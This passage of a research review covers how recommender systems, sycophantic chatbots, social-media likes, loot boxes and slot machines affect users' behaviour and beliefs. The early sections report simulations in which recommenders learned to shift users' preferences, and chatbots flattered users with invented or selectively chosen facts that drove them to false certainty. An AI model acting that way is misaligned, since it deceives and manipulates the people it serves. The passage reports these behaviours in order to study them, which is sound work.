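The recommender learned to do something like this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out which side the user was on, and most of the second quarter showing articles from the other side. Then it switched to articles the user agreed with. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, but gave centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift, what they already liked. A cruder program, which picked sources at random for a while and then stuck with the most successful one, got about as many clicks. The tampering therefore gained few extra clicks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans got the same strategy each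 time they retrained the recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation shows that a system can find and exploit such an effect, but not that real people respond this way. They also use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, and the simulation represents all three only as a probability of clicking. A real reader might click on more left-wing headlines because right-wing ones had annoyed her, without believing anything new.

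Training a system only to predict a user's next action doesn't reward it for planning ahead like this. X's published formula looks short-sighted in this sense, since it scores each post by the reactions that post is likely to get. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that developers can make a short-sighted system far-sighted by accident. The researchers gave simple programs a game in which one of two options added half a point to the current round's reward but took a full point off the next round's. Programs trained to maximise only the current round's reward chose that option, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often gave up the extra half point, although each still learned only from the current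 round's reward. This happened because the copying favoured programs whose earlier choices had increased their later rewards.

Krueger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy news recommender. Copying the best programs made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. Again, the researchers had assumed that users would change, with each user becoming more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top of the page. The experiment showed that a change in training can make a system shift users' interests more, even when its stated goal stays the same. Engineers who test many versions of a feed and keep whichever brings people back most often might have the same effect as the copying, though Krueger and colleagues did not test that.

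Even a short-sighted system can change people without having learned to do so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found that a short-sighted recommender pushed simulated users towards one set of preferences, though less strongly than a recommender trained on long-term engagement. Because people's tastes change anyway, they proposed estimating how preferences would have changed under random recommendations and treating large departures from that as suspect. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one. A third recommender, penalised for such departures, did better than both and still kept users engaged.

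That ranking depends on treating the changes under random recommendations as safe. A recommender that gave a bored teenager a lifelong interest in astronomy might look suspect too. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless systems, and they propose treating a flag as a reason to look more closely.

For a real system to learn to change its users, its recommendations must have lasting effects on them, and the changed users must bring more reward. The training must also link that reward to the earlier recommendations and have enough data to detect that link. Companies have used the relevant kind of training. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that applied reinforcement learning to recommendations. There is much less evidence that the other conditions hold. All three papers relied on simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that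 the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The simulated users in these studies change just from being shown content. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that real people are much harder to influence.

Mercier's argument begins with evolution. If people believed whatever they heard, liars would exploit them, and they would eventually do better to stop listening. Since people still listen to one another, they must have ways of telling good information from bad, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and has a reason to mislead them. When they are too tired or distracted to do this properly, he expects them to become more stubborn,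 because their default is to reject claims that don't fit their existing beliefs.

Mercier also argues that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that they work best on people who already agree. Even when people profess a false belief, they often do little about it. In 2016 a rumour spread online that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive. One man went there with a rifle to free them, but almost no one else who claimed to believe the rumour tried to rescue them. Mercier takes this as a sign that they didn't believe it in the way they believed ordinary facts about their surroundings. If he is right, the feed could keep Nadia up until eleven every night without changing her beliefs much.

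The evolutionary argument shows at most that listening to other people benefited our ancestors on average. It doesn't show that vigilance works well on a feed, where a reader may not know who wrote a post or why it was ranked highly. The clearest evidence against Mercier would come from an experiment that randomly exposed some people to a false claim and found that they acted on it and suffered real harm, for instance by refusing a treatment they needed. The evidence would be stronger still if the claim contradicted their earlier beliefs. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which seeing a fake news story made people rate it as more accurate. This is weaker evidence against Mercier, because people risk nothing by giving a story a higher rating.

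Flattery is harder to guard against because it agrees with what the listener already thinks, so it easily passes when she checks it against her beliefs.

### How flattery could mislead a perfect reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether flattery could mislead an ideal Bayesian, a perfect reasoner who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In their example, vaccines are safe, but she starts out undecided and is trying to find out whether they are.

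In each round she tells the chatbot what she thinks. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A flattering chatbot reports whatever best supports what she has just said, even if it has to make something up. It isn't set up to convince her of any particular view.

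Each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The first raises her belief from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She becomes more than 99% sure once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve. If the chatbot is impartial, the chance of this ever happening is below 1%, because most of its reports are of safety. If the chatbot flatters her, each report of danger makes her more likely to voice the same fear in the next round, and so to receive another report that supports it.

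Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of flattery. The share of simulated users who became at least 99% sure of the falsehood rose with the rate, reaching half when the chatbot always flattered. A chatbot that made random claims, regardless of what the user had said, misled fewer users at every rate, so agreeing with users did more harm than false information alone.

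This result depends on the user wrongly believing that the chatbot is impartial. Her calculations are perfect, but she treats each report as a fair sample of the facts when the chatbot may have chosen or invented it to match what she said. She makes much the same mistake as someone who counts thirty copies of one post as thirty pieces of evidence.

A flattering chatbot that is forced to tell the truth can still mislead the user by leaving things out. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts it can choose from will support her claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), whereas a fact picked at random would do so 40% of the time. In the simulations, the truthful flatterer caused fewer false certainties than one that made things up, but more than an impartial chatbot, even when it flattered her in only one reply in ten.

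Chandra and colleagues then gave the user the kind of vigilance that Mercier describes. She now knows that the chatbot may flatter her and how it would do so, but not how often it does. She uses each reply to update her beliefs about both the chatbot and vaccines. If it agrees with everything she says, she soon learns to discount its replies and remains unsure about vaccines.

False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. The difference was clear when the chatbot flattered this user in 10% to 50% of its replies. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that the risk began to fall. A chatbot that flattered her using only true facts was more dangerous to her than one that made things up, probably because its flattery was harder to detect.

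This user starts out treating every rate of flattery as equally likely. By probability theory, averaged over those rates, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. Her knowledge of the flattery therefore protects her well, as Mercier would expect. Chandra and colleagues agree that the remaining increase in risk is small in some cases, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

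Real users may do worse than the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of talking to a chatbot. He eventually suspected it of flattering him, but his delusion continued. Real users may also do better, because they can ask a doctor or look up a fact, while the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths derived a related result about flattery and also tested it on human volunteers.

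## Posting records and laboratory tests of likes and unpredictable rewards

Critics of social media often borrow from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how animals respond to rewards. They compare the user to a rat pressing a bar for food, with likes in place of pellets. Researchers have tested this comparison using the posting histories of thousands of people and experiments that lasted from half an hour to a week. Most of this work measures behavior, such as how soon people post again or how much effort they will make to get time on TikTok, and very little of it measures beliefs.

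### Reinforcement schedules

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that decides which actions earn a reward. In Skinner's early experiments, a rat that pressed a bar got a food pellet either every time or never. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), an edition of the book he wrote with Charles Ferster, describes how he later rewarded only the first press after a minute had passed, and was amazed that the rat pressed more. He then gave a pellet after a fixed number of presses, in sessions that sometimes lasted 24 hours, and got a very different pattern.

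Skinner recorded these patterns with a pen that moved one step at each response while paper tape ran beneath it, so faster responding drew a steeper line. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, he reported steady response rates that differed by a factor of about 600.

On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of actions, and on an interval schedule they depend on elapsed time. Either kind can be fixed or variable. Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, a textbook figure drawn from Skinner's work with pigeons, shows that ratio schedules produce faster responding than interval schedules, and that variable schedules produce steadier responding than fixed ones.

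A pigeon on a ratio schedule gets food twice as often if it pecks twice as fast, whereas on an interval schedule most of the extra pecks bring no food. If food comes after every fiftieth peck, the pigeon tends to pause after eating, when the next meal is furthest away. If the number varies, the next peck might always bring food, so no moment is better than another for a rest.

Unpredictable rewards also make it hard to tell when the rewards have stopped. If each action has a one-in-ten chance of a reward, ten failures in a row will happen 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and twenty in a row 12%. Someone who had always got a reward would notice the change after a failure or two, but someone on this schedule couldn't be sure after twenty. Carrying on is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning, because the failures are weak evidence that the rewards have stopped.

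The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022) quotes Skinner's view that the variable-ratio schedule underlies all gambling, where it keeps people very active for little net reward. He thought the same schedule also drove scientists, inventors and artists. In *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4*, also from the Foundation, he remarked that people usually attribute such persistence to dedication rather than compulsion.

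### Prediction errors

Theories of reward learning describe how each reward changes what a person expects. The prediction error is the reward someone gets minus the reward they expected. A simple rule for learning from it is:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose Omar expects 10 likes on a photo and gets 20, and his learning rate is 0.2. His error is 10, so he now expects 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. If his next photo also gets 20, the error is 8 and his expectation rises to 13.6. If every photo got exactly 20 likes, his expectation would approach 20 and his errors would shrink towards zero.

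Unpredictable rewards keep producing prediction errors, which are differences between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. Suppose Omar finds a new message one time in five when he refreshes an app. If a message counts as 1 and an empty screen as 0, he will come to expect about 0.2. A message then gives an error of 0.8, and an empty screen gives an error of −0.2. Over many refreshes the errors average out to zero, but each refresh still surprises him a little.

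Dopamine cells respond in much the same way. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they become more active when a reward is better than predicted, become less active when it is worse, and don't respond to a fully predicted reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy over how the brain computes them. Animals learn about all sorts of rewards from prediction errors, including food, so a dopamine response alone isn't a sign of addiction or poor judgement, though the popular claim that unpredictable likes hook people through dopamine starts from this research.

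### Which parts of social media fit the schedule

People often describe everything rewarding on social media as a variable-ratio reward, but the parts of an app work differently.

| What happens | What the reward depends on | Closest schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The user swipes to the next video | The number of swipes | Variable ratio |
| The user posts a photo | The number of posts and how others react | Ratio, with rewards of varying size |
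| The user checks for new likes | Mostly the time since the last check | Variable interval |
| A notification arrives | Other people's actions, or the app's timing | None: it signals that a reward may be waiting |

Swiping through videos is the closest match. A user who enjoys one video in eight will find good ones sooner if she swipes faster. The match is still imperfect, because the ranking system changes the odds as it learns what she likes, whereas Skinner set the rule for his pigeons in advance.

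Likes build up whether or not people check for them, so Skinner's results suggest that people will check steadily, but less often than they would on a ratio schedule.

### Likes and the timing of posts

In 2021 researchers tested whether likes affect how soon people post again. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

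In their model, a user who posts in quick succession has to put in more effort, while one who waits misses out on likes. If C stands for the effort involved, the cost of waiting a given number of days is:

cost = C ÷ days waited + average likes per day × days waited

Suppose C is 40 and a user averages 10 likes a day. Waiting one day carries a penalty of 50, two days 40 and four days 50, so two days is best. If she averages 40 likes a day, the best wait falls to one day. In the model, she adjusts her timing after each post according to the prediction error, so she doesn't need to do this calculation.

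For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one without learning. When a user's estimated rate of reward was high, the gap before the next post was about 18%, or about eight hours, shorter than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were 8% to 18% shorter.

Bursts of posting may explain part of this difference, because the estimated rate of reward depends partly on how quickly the person has been posting. A separate test accounted for earlier gaps between posts and found that likes still helped predict the next gap. Even so, someone on holiday may take better photos, get more likes and post more often without the likes influencing her.

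The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 176 people, who could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. The participants thought the likes came from other people in the study. They waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

The experiment is good evidence that likes can make people post sooner, at least for half an hour. It didn't test the effect of unpredictability, because the researchers changed the number of likes and left them random in both halves. To test that, they would have had to give two groups the same number of likes, at random to one and in a regular pattern to the other.

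Likes had much less effect in a later study of Twitter. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 million posts by 7,736 users in three datasets. They tested whether people posted more than usual the day after getting more likes than usual, allowing for how much they had posted the day before.

In the largest dataset, an increase of one standard deviation (SD) in likes went with an increase of only 0.03 SD in the next day's posting. In the second dataset, the increase was 0.006 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. In the third, the next day's posting decreased slightly, by 0.017 SD.

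Mirea and colleagues suggest that the third group responded differently because its members got fewer likes overall. Within each dataset, some people posted more after extra likes and others posted less, and an average near zero can hide both responses. The researchers also didn't know when each like arrived, so they counted it on the day of the post and would have missed a burst of posting later that day. The 18% on Instagram and the 0.03 SD on Twitter are on different scales, so we can't say how many times larger one is. But if likes affected everyone the way food pellets affect a hungry rat, the effect should at least have had the same sign in all three datasets.

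In all three, the link between likes and posting was stronger among people with signs of depression, by 0.008 to 0.026 SD. These differences are small, and the records can't show whether depression makes people care more about likes or depending on likes makes them depressed.

### When posting becomes a habit

Habit may be one reason likes have so little effect on many users. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, argue that rewards matter most to people who post only occasionally. After many repetitions, seeing the app icon or feeling bored is enough to trigger posting.

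They first reanalysed Instagram records from the same source as the 2021 study. Likes led infrequent posters to post again sooner but had little effect on frequent ones. This is a weak test because frequent posters have shorter gaps between posts by definition, so posting frequency and the time to the next post are hard to separate.

They then followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Assistants checked the users' accounts about every 15 minutes during the day and evening, so they knew which reactions had arrived before each new post. The participants also rated how automatic their posting was, such as whether they posted "without thinking". People with weak habits posted again sooner when their last post had drawn more likes and hearts, but people with strong habits did not. When Anderson and Wood measured habit by how often people had posted in the past month, the pattern was similar, but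 the effect on infrequent posters was small enough to be due to chance.

The habitual posters still rated feedback at least as important as other people did, and were at least as likely to predict that it would make them post more. This prediction was wrong, though the study gives no reason to think that Facebook caused the mistake.

Another test came from Facebook's redesign in April 2007, which made friends' posts more prominent and added a box inviting users to say what they were doing. In the following month, the gaps between posts shrank by roughly 10% among people who had been posting about once a week, but grew by roughly 40% among people who had been posting daily. The daily posters later returned to their old pace. If rewards were driving them, a more rewarding page should have sped them up too. They probably slowed down because the cues they were used to had moved. Anderson and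 Wood (2021) had already found that a 2008 redesign slowed only frequent, habitual users. No comparison group kept the old page in 2007, but the researchers found no such pattern around dates a month later, when the page had not changed.

Habit can also get in the way of judgement. Anderson and Wood cite research in which frequent Facebook users were more likely to fall for phishing scams, even when they were keen to protect their privacy. They seem to have clicked before thinking. Frequent users may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that habit was to blame. Experiments on the sharing of false news offer a more direct test.

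### Learning to sound outraged

Likes may also influence what people write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a program to recognise moral outrage, using 26,000 tweets that people had labelled. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of them had tweeted about the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the US Supreme Court in 2018, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

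When users' outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they posted 2% to 3% more outraged tweets the next day. As reward learning predicts, users expressed more outrage after getting more feedback than their average for the past week. Getting less than average reduced outrage in the Kavanaugh group but had no reliable effect in the other group. Feedback had a smaller effect on people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

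Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 120 people. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network, then spent 30 rounds choosing whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. Their task was to earn as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and people's odds of choosing it rose by about 10% a round on average. They also picked up the network's tone before receiving any likes. After seeing a feed in which three quarters of the tweets were outraged, they favoured outrage by about five to one in the first round.

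In the second experiment, participants who got more likes for neutral tweets learned to post those instead. So people can learn from likes to sound calm as well as angry, depending on what the audience rewards. A ranking system that shows angry posts to more people also gives their authors more chances to collect likes.

The participants had an incentive to please an audience and worked out how to do it, which is a sign of good learning. Nobody measured whether they felt angrier afterwards or believed anything new. The Twitter records don't measure this either, since people can write an outraged tweet without feeling much outrage.

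*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers overestimated how outraged the people posting were, especially readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. Its experiments showed that this mistake led people to overestimate how outraged, extreme and hostile to one another whole groups were. These are mistaken beliefs, so they count as damage to reasoning in a way that faster posting does not. The finding doesn't show that likes are responsible. But if likes lead people to express more outrage than they feel, their readers will find it even harder to judge what they think.

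### How many people are addicted?

Many people say they are addicted to social media, but far fewer report the symptoms. In 2025 Anderson and Wood surveyed 380 American adults who, according to Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll*, used Instagram at least monthly. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* reports that 18% felt at least somewhat addicted and 5% firmly so, but only 2% showed symptoms of addiction. The 2% figure is rough because it represents about eight people.

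Other surveys give much higher figures. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* found that 18.3% of 720 students aged 18 to 25 in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh passed the cutoff on the Bergen scale, a common questionnaire about symptoms such as withdrawal and relapse. That share depends on where the cutoff is set.

If the American figures are right, most people who call themselves addicted are mistaken. The researchers suggest that news coverage contributes to the mistake by describing frequent use as addiction (Nature Asia, 2025). They also found a link between the label and people blaming both themselves and the platform more for their overuse. People may still find it hard to cut down. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson tells readers not to feel bad if they struggle to control their use: "It's designed that way."

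Social media addiction isn't a recognised diagnosis, and researchers usually measure it by adapting questionnaires about drugs or other addictions. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in behaviour instead. According to one leading theory, drugs make people want them more and more without enjoying them more. Addicted people may also keep working for a drug after it has lost its appeal.

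In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 repeatedly chose whether to make an effort to earn time on TikTok or, in another session, on Netflix. The researchers estimated wanting from how readily people accepted these offers, regardless of the effort and reward involved, and measured liking by asking how much they enjoyed each service. Wanting differed between the two services by less than 0.1 SD (plausible range about −0.1 to 0.3 SD). The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, as the addiction theory predicts, but this was because people liked TikTok less, not because they wanted it more.

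That result fits drug addiction poorly. It better fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves, in which people keep consuming things that bring them little value. People were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix, although they enjoyed TikTok less.

The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. The self-described addicts did not clearly want TikTok more, though the evidence only slightly favoured no difference. They did like it more, by about 0.4 SD. In one condition, everyone used TikTok in black and white with the sound off. This made it much less enjoyable, particularly for the self-described addicts, but they were no more likely than the others to keep working for it anyway. Scores on the Bergen scale were unrelated to any of the three signs of addiction.

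However, making TikTok grey and silent didn't reduce measured wanting across the whole sample, even though people's enjoyment fell by almost one standard deviation. Perhaps everyone was working to watch TikTok partly out of habit. Or perhaps the measure isn't very sensitive and could also have missed a real difference between the groups. Gunschera and colleagues acknowledge that wanting is hard to measure and that they didn't test other features of addiction, such as difficulty resisting impulses.

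The task also measured how willing people were to start using TikTok, but many people complain that they can't stop. Someone may do no extra work for a few minutes of videos in a laboratory and still be watching them at midnight after planning to sleep at eleven. Economists have tried to estimate this kind of overuse by paying people to cut down and by offering them limits on their phones.

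## Random rewards in games and gambling machines

In games and gambling machines, designers set the odds of a random reward, and players often pay for each try. On social media, chance rewards depend mostly on what other people post. It is therefore easier in games and gambling to work out what a random reward costs and to test whether players understand their chances.

### What a 1% chance costs

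A loot box is a package of random virtual items, such as costumes or weapons, that players can earn or buy. Gacha games, which people mostly play on phones, use similar random draws. Their name comes from gachapon, Japanese toy vending machines, as *How gacha gaming and life quality shape problem gambling risk* explains. Players typically pay for draws with an in-game currency, which they can earn slowly by playing or buy with real money.

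Suppose Priya wants a character that has a 1% chance of appearing in each $2 draw. On average she will need 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 draws, which cost $200. The chance that she still lacks the character after n draws is 0.99 to the power n.

| Draws | Cost | Chance of still lacking the character |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | 61% |
| 100 | $200 | 37% |
| 200 | $400 | 13% |
| 300 | $600 | 5% |

More than a third of players will still not have the character after 100 draws. Someone who reads "1%" as "once in every hundred draws" will not expect this. After 100 failed draws, Priya still needs another 100 on average, so if she thinks the character is now due, she is committing the gambler's fallacy.

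Many gacha games make that belief true by guaranteeing the prize after a set number of failures. If Priya's game guarantees the character on the hundredth draw, the average cost falls to about $127, and she can never pay more than $200. The guarantee can also make it sensible to continue even when it was a mistake to start. Suppose the character is worth $50 to her. She shouldn't start, because the average cost is $127. But if she starts anyway and fails 90 times, she should carry on, because the character will now cost her at most $20 more.

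Limited-time offers add a deadline. Garea, Drummond and colleagues note in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box* that some items appear in loot boxes only around Halloween. If Priya's count of failures resets when the offer ends, she has to finish tonight or lose her progress. A daily streak, which gives better rewards for each consecutive day of play and restarts after a missed day, uses the same fear of loss. A streak need not be random, and a player can understand it perfectly and still resent having to log in on holiday.

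### What gambling machines show their players

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing machine gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas, and described what she learned in *Addiction by Design* (2012). Designers made play fast and continuous to increase players' time on the machine. Heavy gamblers told her that they weren't really playing to win. They wanted to stay in "the zone", a state of absorption in which time, money and other people stopped mattering. Interviews can't show how much of this the machines caused. But if these gamblers described themselves accurately, correcting their beliefs about the odds might not have stopped them.

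Some features of gambling machines give players a false picture of their results. On a modern slot machine, a player can bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of someone who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. She has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

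In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) had people play a realistic simulator on which these outcomes came with either the usual cheerful sound or a negative one that matched the actual result. With the negative sound, players treated the outcomes more like losses, as measured by how long they paused before the next spin. In some conditions, they also gave lower estimates of how often they had won. A sound can therefore distort people's memory of their own results, even when the correct figure is on the screen.

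A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing at no cost to the machine's owner. Manufacturers can produce them deliberately. According to *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, many machines have reels weighted so that symbols next to the jackpot symbol come up more often than they would by chance. A player who judges the odds by how often she sees the jackpot symbol just above the line will therefore overestimate her chance of hitting the jackpot.

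Just missing the bullseye at darts is some evidence of skill, but a near miss on a slot machine is not. A player who takes it as a sign that she is getting better has an illusion of control, the belief that she can influence a chance outcome.

The evidence that near misses keep people playing is mixed, although the effect is well known. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites several studies in which people played for longer when about 30% of spins were near misses. But Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the research and found it inconsistent. They then trained pigeons, and later people, on a simple slot machine and measured how long they kept responding after the wins stopped. Near misses did not clearly keep them responding for longer than losses that looked nothing like a win.

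*Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that when two machines pay out equally often, people prefer the one with more near misses, whereas pigeons tend to avoid it. These results don't contradict those of Pisklak and colleagues, because preferring one machine to another is different from continuing to play. They suggest that the human preference comes from how people interpret a near miss, since simple reward learning should affect pigeons too.

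### Hiding the odds and showing the winners

Games also have ways of making a prize look more likely than it is. The shooter *Apex Legends* lists a 7.4% chance that a pack contains at least one "legendary" item, but players usually want a particular item. If there were 50 equally likely legendary items, the chance of getting a particular one would be about 0.15%. Other games display a message whenever someone wins a rare prize, but not when someone fails to win one.

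In *What drives demand for loot boxes?* (2024), Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner tested both practices on 617 people in Britain. Participants said how much they would pay for lotteries with a 1% chance of a top prize of 100 to 180 coins, a higher chance of 10 coins, and otherwise no prize. One group saw all the odds, and a second saw only the combined chance of winning either prize. A third saw all the odds plus the five best results from 400 draws, and a fourth saw the combined chance plus the five best results.

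Hiding the odds raised the average bid by 45%, showing the best results raised it by 43%, and doing both doubled it. Participants also estimated how many times they would win the top prize in 100 draws. The right answer was 1, but hiding the odds raised the average estimate by about 12, and doing both raised it by about 17. People who didn't know how the chance was divided between the two prizes tended to split it equally.

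The correct figure was given by 85% of people who saw only the odds, but by 62% of those who also saw the five best results. Those results should not have misled anyone. Participants knew how the researchers had picked them, and a 1% prize will come up about four times in 400 draws, so the four top prizes in the list were what someone who knew the odds should expect.

In that experiment the researchers chose how to present the lottery, whereas Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) let sellers choose in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*. In their study, 401 participants acted as sellers and set the prices for 401 buyers. When sellers could hide the odds, show the best results or do both, they did at least one 91% of the time. They expected buyers to overestimate their chances, and buyers did.

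| What buyers saw | Average bid (coins) | Expected top prizes in 100 draws (correct answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All the odds | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| All the odds and the best results | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| Combined odds | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Combined odds and the best results | 23.1 | 21.2 |

These experiments come closer than any other research on games to showing damage to reasoning, because a change in presentation made people's beliefs less accurate and they paid more. Buyers who saw all the odds of the plain lottery still offered, on average, about three times what it was worth.

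The false beliefs may not have caused all the extra spending. In the 2025 experiment, the presentation made no reliable difference to bids once Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues adjusted for buyers' beliefs. In the earlier experiment, the same adjustment cut the effect of using both tricks from 10 coins to 6, which is still substantial. Cordes and colleagues then ran a better test by changing the beliefs directly. They told a new group that the two prizes were not equally likely and gave them unbiased information about the odds. People's estimates became more accurate, but their bids hardly fell.

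Governments that rely on disclosure rules need to enforce them. Britain's games industry promised to publish the odds for every loot box, but *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* found that only 7 of 81 iPhone games did so for all the boxes that researchers came across in an hour of play.

### Where the money comes from

A small number of players provide most of the revenue. *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) uses complete records for 2.5 million users of a mobile puzzle game, in which loot boxes brought in 96% of the revenue. The 1.5% of players known in the industry as whales accounted for 90% of it.

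Game companies argue that such people are simply keen on the game and buy loot boxes to do better at it. If so, they should play more after drawing a useful character. Ordinary players did, but whales with a reasonably strong collection hardly changed how much they played. Amano and Simonov estimate that whales get 97% of a loot box's value from opening it, whereas other players get almost 90% from using what is inside. The 97% covers all the value that a character's usefulness can't explain, which might include habit or the pleasure of completing a collection as well as the thrill of the draw.

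*Secondary analysis of loot box data* combined surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers and found that the top 5% of spenders, who spent over $100 a month, provided half the revenue. People with more symptoms of problem gambling tended to spend more (a correlation of 0.34), while spending had almost no correlation with earnings (0.02).

Cordes and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever spent more on loot boxes than they had planned. The 66 who said yes bid about 20 coins for the experimental lotteries, while the others bid about 13. They also expected more top prizes, 15 in 100 draws rather than 11.5, but that difference could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that overspenders misjudge the odds more than other people. They may just like the draw more, as Schüll's gamblers liked the zone.

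Researchers know less about the other false beliefs, such as the belief that a win is due after a run of losses or that a lucky ritual helps. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2* calls the evidence linking beliefs about gambling to loot boxes limited.

### Do loot boxes make gamblers, or attract them?

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems. Garea and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means that each accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The results varied greatly between studies, all of which measured spending and gambling problems at the same time.

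The link between loot boxes and problem gambling could arise because people prone to gambling seek these games out, or because they spend heavily on everything. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that problem gambling had a much weaker link with spending on items whose contents players knew in advance than with spending on loot boxes. This is evidence against the second explanation but not the first.

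To find out whether loot box spending comes before gambling, Brooks and Clark surveyed 415 young gamers who said they didn't gamble and contacted them again six months later (*The gamblers of the future?*). Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling, but spending on non-random items did not predict this. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) repeated the study in British Columbia (*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*). Only 54 of their non-gamblers returned, and only 7 of these had started gambling. The link with loot boxes was in the same direction but could easily have been chance. It looked stronger when the researchers combined their data with the earlier results, but the combined analysis is not an independent check. Loot box spending did predict how much money people later spent on gambling.

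Even a large study of this kind wouldn't refute the reply, because someone who likes gambling may buy loot boxes at 19 and visit a casino at 20. Of the 83 people who told Palmer and colleagues at the start that they didn't currently gamble, 35 had gambled before.

In March 2019, the game *Heroes of the Storm* stopped selling loot boxes but kept selling other items. Zendle (2019), in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, surveyed 112 players before and after the change. The average monthly spending of the 15 problem gamblers fell from $84 to $48, while players with no gambling problems averaged $8.47 both times. With so few problem gamblers, the drop was statistically significant in one test but not in another, and the study didn't compare the game with one that kept its loot boxes.

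If the drop in spending was real, the reply is partly right, since these people already had gambling problems. But it doesn't show that loot boxes are harmless, because the same people spent less once the boxes were removed. The reply also doesn't apply to the lottery experiments, which randomly assigned people to see the misleading version. The evidence that presentation distorts beliefs about a draw is therefore much stronger than the evidence that loot boxes turn people into gamblers.

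None of these studies tested whether players' beliefs about anything outside games and gambling became less accurate. Later gambling is a change in behaviour, and the mistaken estimates were about the lottery or machine people were playing. A direct test would have some people play for several weeks with announcements of rare wins and others play without them, then ask everyone to judge unrelated risks, such as the chance of a burglary. Social media users also see a selected sample of other people's lives and opinions, so they might make the same mistake as the lottery buyers. However, they have other sources of information about the world, while the lottery buyers had only what the seller showed them.

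## Experiments on simulated feeds, sharing and accuracy

In experiments with simulated feeds, researchers pick a few posts, show them to people and ask what they think straight afterwards. If the researchers know which claims are true, they can measure how accurately people judge them, as well as what they click on.

### Five ways to pick three posts

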